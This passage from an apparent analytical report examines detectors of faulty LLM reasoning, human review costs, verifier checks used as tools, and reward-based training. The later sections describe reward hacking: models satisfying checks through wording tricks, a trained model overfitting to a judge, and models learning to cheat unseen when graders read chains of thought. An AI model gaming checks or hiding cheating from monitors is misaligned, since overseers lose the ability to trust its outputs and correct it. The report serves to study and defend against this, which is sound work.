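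LLaMA's wrong training traces arguably leave little to repair, since only about 16% had a correct stretch before their first false equation. In the rest, either no equation was false or the first one was, so a retry had to start the problem again. Retries that used the diagnosis still did somewhat better, solving 18.5% of the failed training questions, compared with 15.1% for those that didn't. Current models may well make more slips that a retry can fix, so both rates need measuring again for each model.

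### Sending flags to a person

The rule needs one more term for human review, because a reviewer's time costs money whether or not the flag is right. If each review costs c and each wrong answer that gets through costs L, review pays when

π > (c + D × L) ÷ [(R + D) × L]

When reviews are free, this reduces to Hegde's rule. In the earlier example, a strong model gave 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and the detector flagged 196 answers, of which only 25 (13%) were wrong. Suppose a review costs 10 euros and a wrong answer costs 200 euros, and the reviewer corrects 80% of wrong answers but spoils 2% of correct ones. The break-even precision is then 14 ÷ 164, or 8.5%.

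So 13% precision is good enough here. The reviews cost 1,960 euros, the corrections save 4,000 and the spoiled answers cost about 680, for a gain of roughly 1,360 euros. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would lose 5,800 euros. But if a wrong answer cost only 50 euros, the break-even precision would be 27%, and reviewing the flagged answers would lose about 1,130 euros, even with the same detector and the same AUROC.

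### Giving the checks to the model as tools

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave GPT-4.1 the AutoPyVerifier checks that had been built to judge its answers. For each benchmark, they let the model call the functions in the best set and instructed it to run at least one on its draft before answering. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | F1 of the checks | Accuracy without and with checks | Correct answers | Net gain as a share of earlier wrong answers |
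|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 80.1 | 36.7% → 43.3% | 22 → 26 of 60 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 79.6 | 39.0% → 42.9% | 71 → 78 of 182 | 6% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 96.4 | 61.7% → 63.3% | 148 → 152 of 240 | 4% |
| IFBench | 81.5 | 34.7% → 51.7% | 104 → 155 of 300 | 26% |

The checks with the highest F1 produced the smallest gain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that GPT-4.1 could act on the IFBench feedback more easily, while the ComplexFuncBench tasks were more complex and already involved many tools. This seems plausible, since a model that has written 48 words instead of 50 can add two, but a failed hotel booking may take several new steps to fix.

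The AIME gain is four problems, which chance could explain. Even if the tools made no correct answers wrong, an exact test would give p = 0.125. The IFBench gain is too large for chance to explain. But the tools were not compared with a plain request to review the draft, which might have produced some of the gain without any checks.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka almost certainly used the same problems to learn the checks and to test them as tools, because they describe no other problems. This matters most for IFBench, where the checks recognise particular phrasings of instructions. If a new question contained an unfamiliar kind of instruction, the code would have no rule for it.

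Another problem with the AIME result is that the main check contains an unexplained "reference_answer". If this was the true answer, the tool would have revealed to GPT-4.1 whether its draft was right, which no tool could do in real use. If it came from a stronger model, that model would account for part of the gain.

### When the check becomes the reward

Retrying or reviewing a flagged output doesn't change the model, but using the check as a training reward does, because training makes outputs that pass more common. The model can pass more often by reasoning better, or by making the same mistakes while avoiding what the check detects.

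Suppose a model is wrong half the time, and a check flags 60% of its wrong traces and 10% of its correct ones, so 65% of all traces pass. If training teaches the model to avoid the flagged wording without improving its reasoning, the check might then flag only 5% of either kind. The pass rate would rise to 95% while accuracy stayed at 50%, and flags would no longer help distinguish wrong traces from correct ones.

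A model could easily satisfy some of the checks described earlier without reasoning any better. It could avoid a penalty for hedging by dropping the word "maybe", or get around AutoPyVerifier's limit on the word "try" by using "attempt". The iGSM checker is much stricter, but it doesn't check which operation joins two quantities, so a model rewarded only for passing it could add where it should subtract.

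Sanders and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Qwen3-4B with language-model judges as the reward. The model learned to satisfy the judges much more easily than to match true answers, and its responses became much shorter around when its training reward peaked. It learned the plain judge's reward fastest, but then seemed to overfit to it, and accuracy on the validation problems suffered.

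The judge with a checklist of known errors did better. With its verdicts as the reward, the model's best accuracy on maths problems rose from 5.5% before this stage of training to within a percentage point of the 16.1% reached when the reward was based on true answers. The checklist reward was useful even though, in the separate classification test, the checklist had made a judge only slightly better at telling wrong maths traces from correct ones.

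The best result rose to 19.9% when the checklist reward included a penalty for very short responses. That is 3.8 points higher than the result from training on true answers, a difference of about 13 of the 340 validation problems, which could be chance. The published comparison also adds the penalty only to the checklist reward. The safest conclusion is that the penalty stopped the model from earning high scores from the judge with very short responses.

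Sanders and colleagues present the checklist as a way to train with few labels, since it needed only 200 traces with known wrong answers, compared with 1,400 labelled problems for the true-answer reward. But they had already fine-tuned the model on 1,600 worked solutions, and they needed 340 more labelled problems to pick the best point in training. Without those 340, nobody could have seen that the model was scoring well with the judge while its accuracy fell. Sanders and colleagues also don't report how well either judge separated the trained model's wrong traces from its correct ones.

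### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that this can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, but notes that changes in training may undermine it. If a grader lowers the reward whenever a chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

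OpenAI tries to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it hasn't always succeeded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. This is reassuring about those training runs, but directly rewarding the content of the reasoning could put far more pressure on it.

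In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Such tests also matter for correctness checks, because a check that worked on an earlier version of a model may not work after further training.

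### The case for rewarding the reasoning

A reward for the final answer also has a loophole, because a correct answer reached by bad reasoning receives full reward. The pen trace that computes 20 ÷ 4 = 5 and then 5 + 3 = 8 would receive the same reward as a valid one. When there is no final answer to match, as in the proofs that Shao and colleagues trained a model to write, the grader has to assess the argument itself.

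There is some evidence that process rewards help. For example, Pronesti and colleagues got gains from rewarding each step of a medical assessment. Their fixed rules are harder to exploit than a judge's opinion because the result doesn't depend on how persuasively the model writes. Process rewards may also be safer in one respect, since rewarding only results encourages any method that gets them, including methods a person would reject.

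One compromise is to grade a solution written for the reader and leave the model's private working ungraded. The grader can then require every step of the solution to be sound without directly rewarding the model for changing its private working. Grading the solution could still affect the private working, since the same model writes both, so the developer would need to keep testing whether the private working remains informative.

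Whichever text the reward covers, the auditor should label a fresh sample of traces from the trained model and remeasure the check's recall and false-positive rate. Keeping a second check out of the reward would give an earlier warning. If the pass rate on the rewarded check rises while the second check flags as many traces as before, the model is probably learning to pass the rewarded check without reasoning better.
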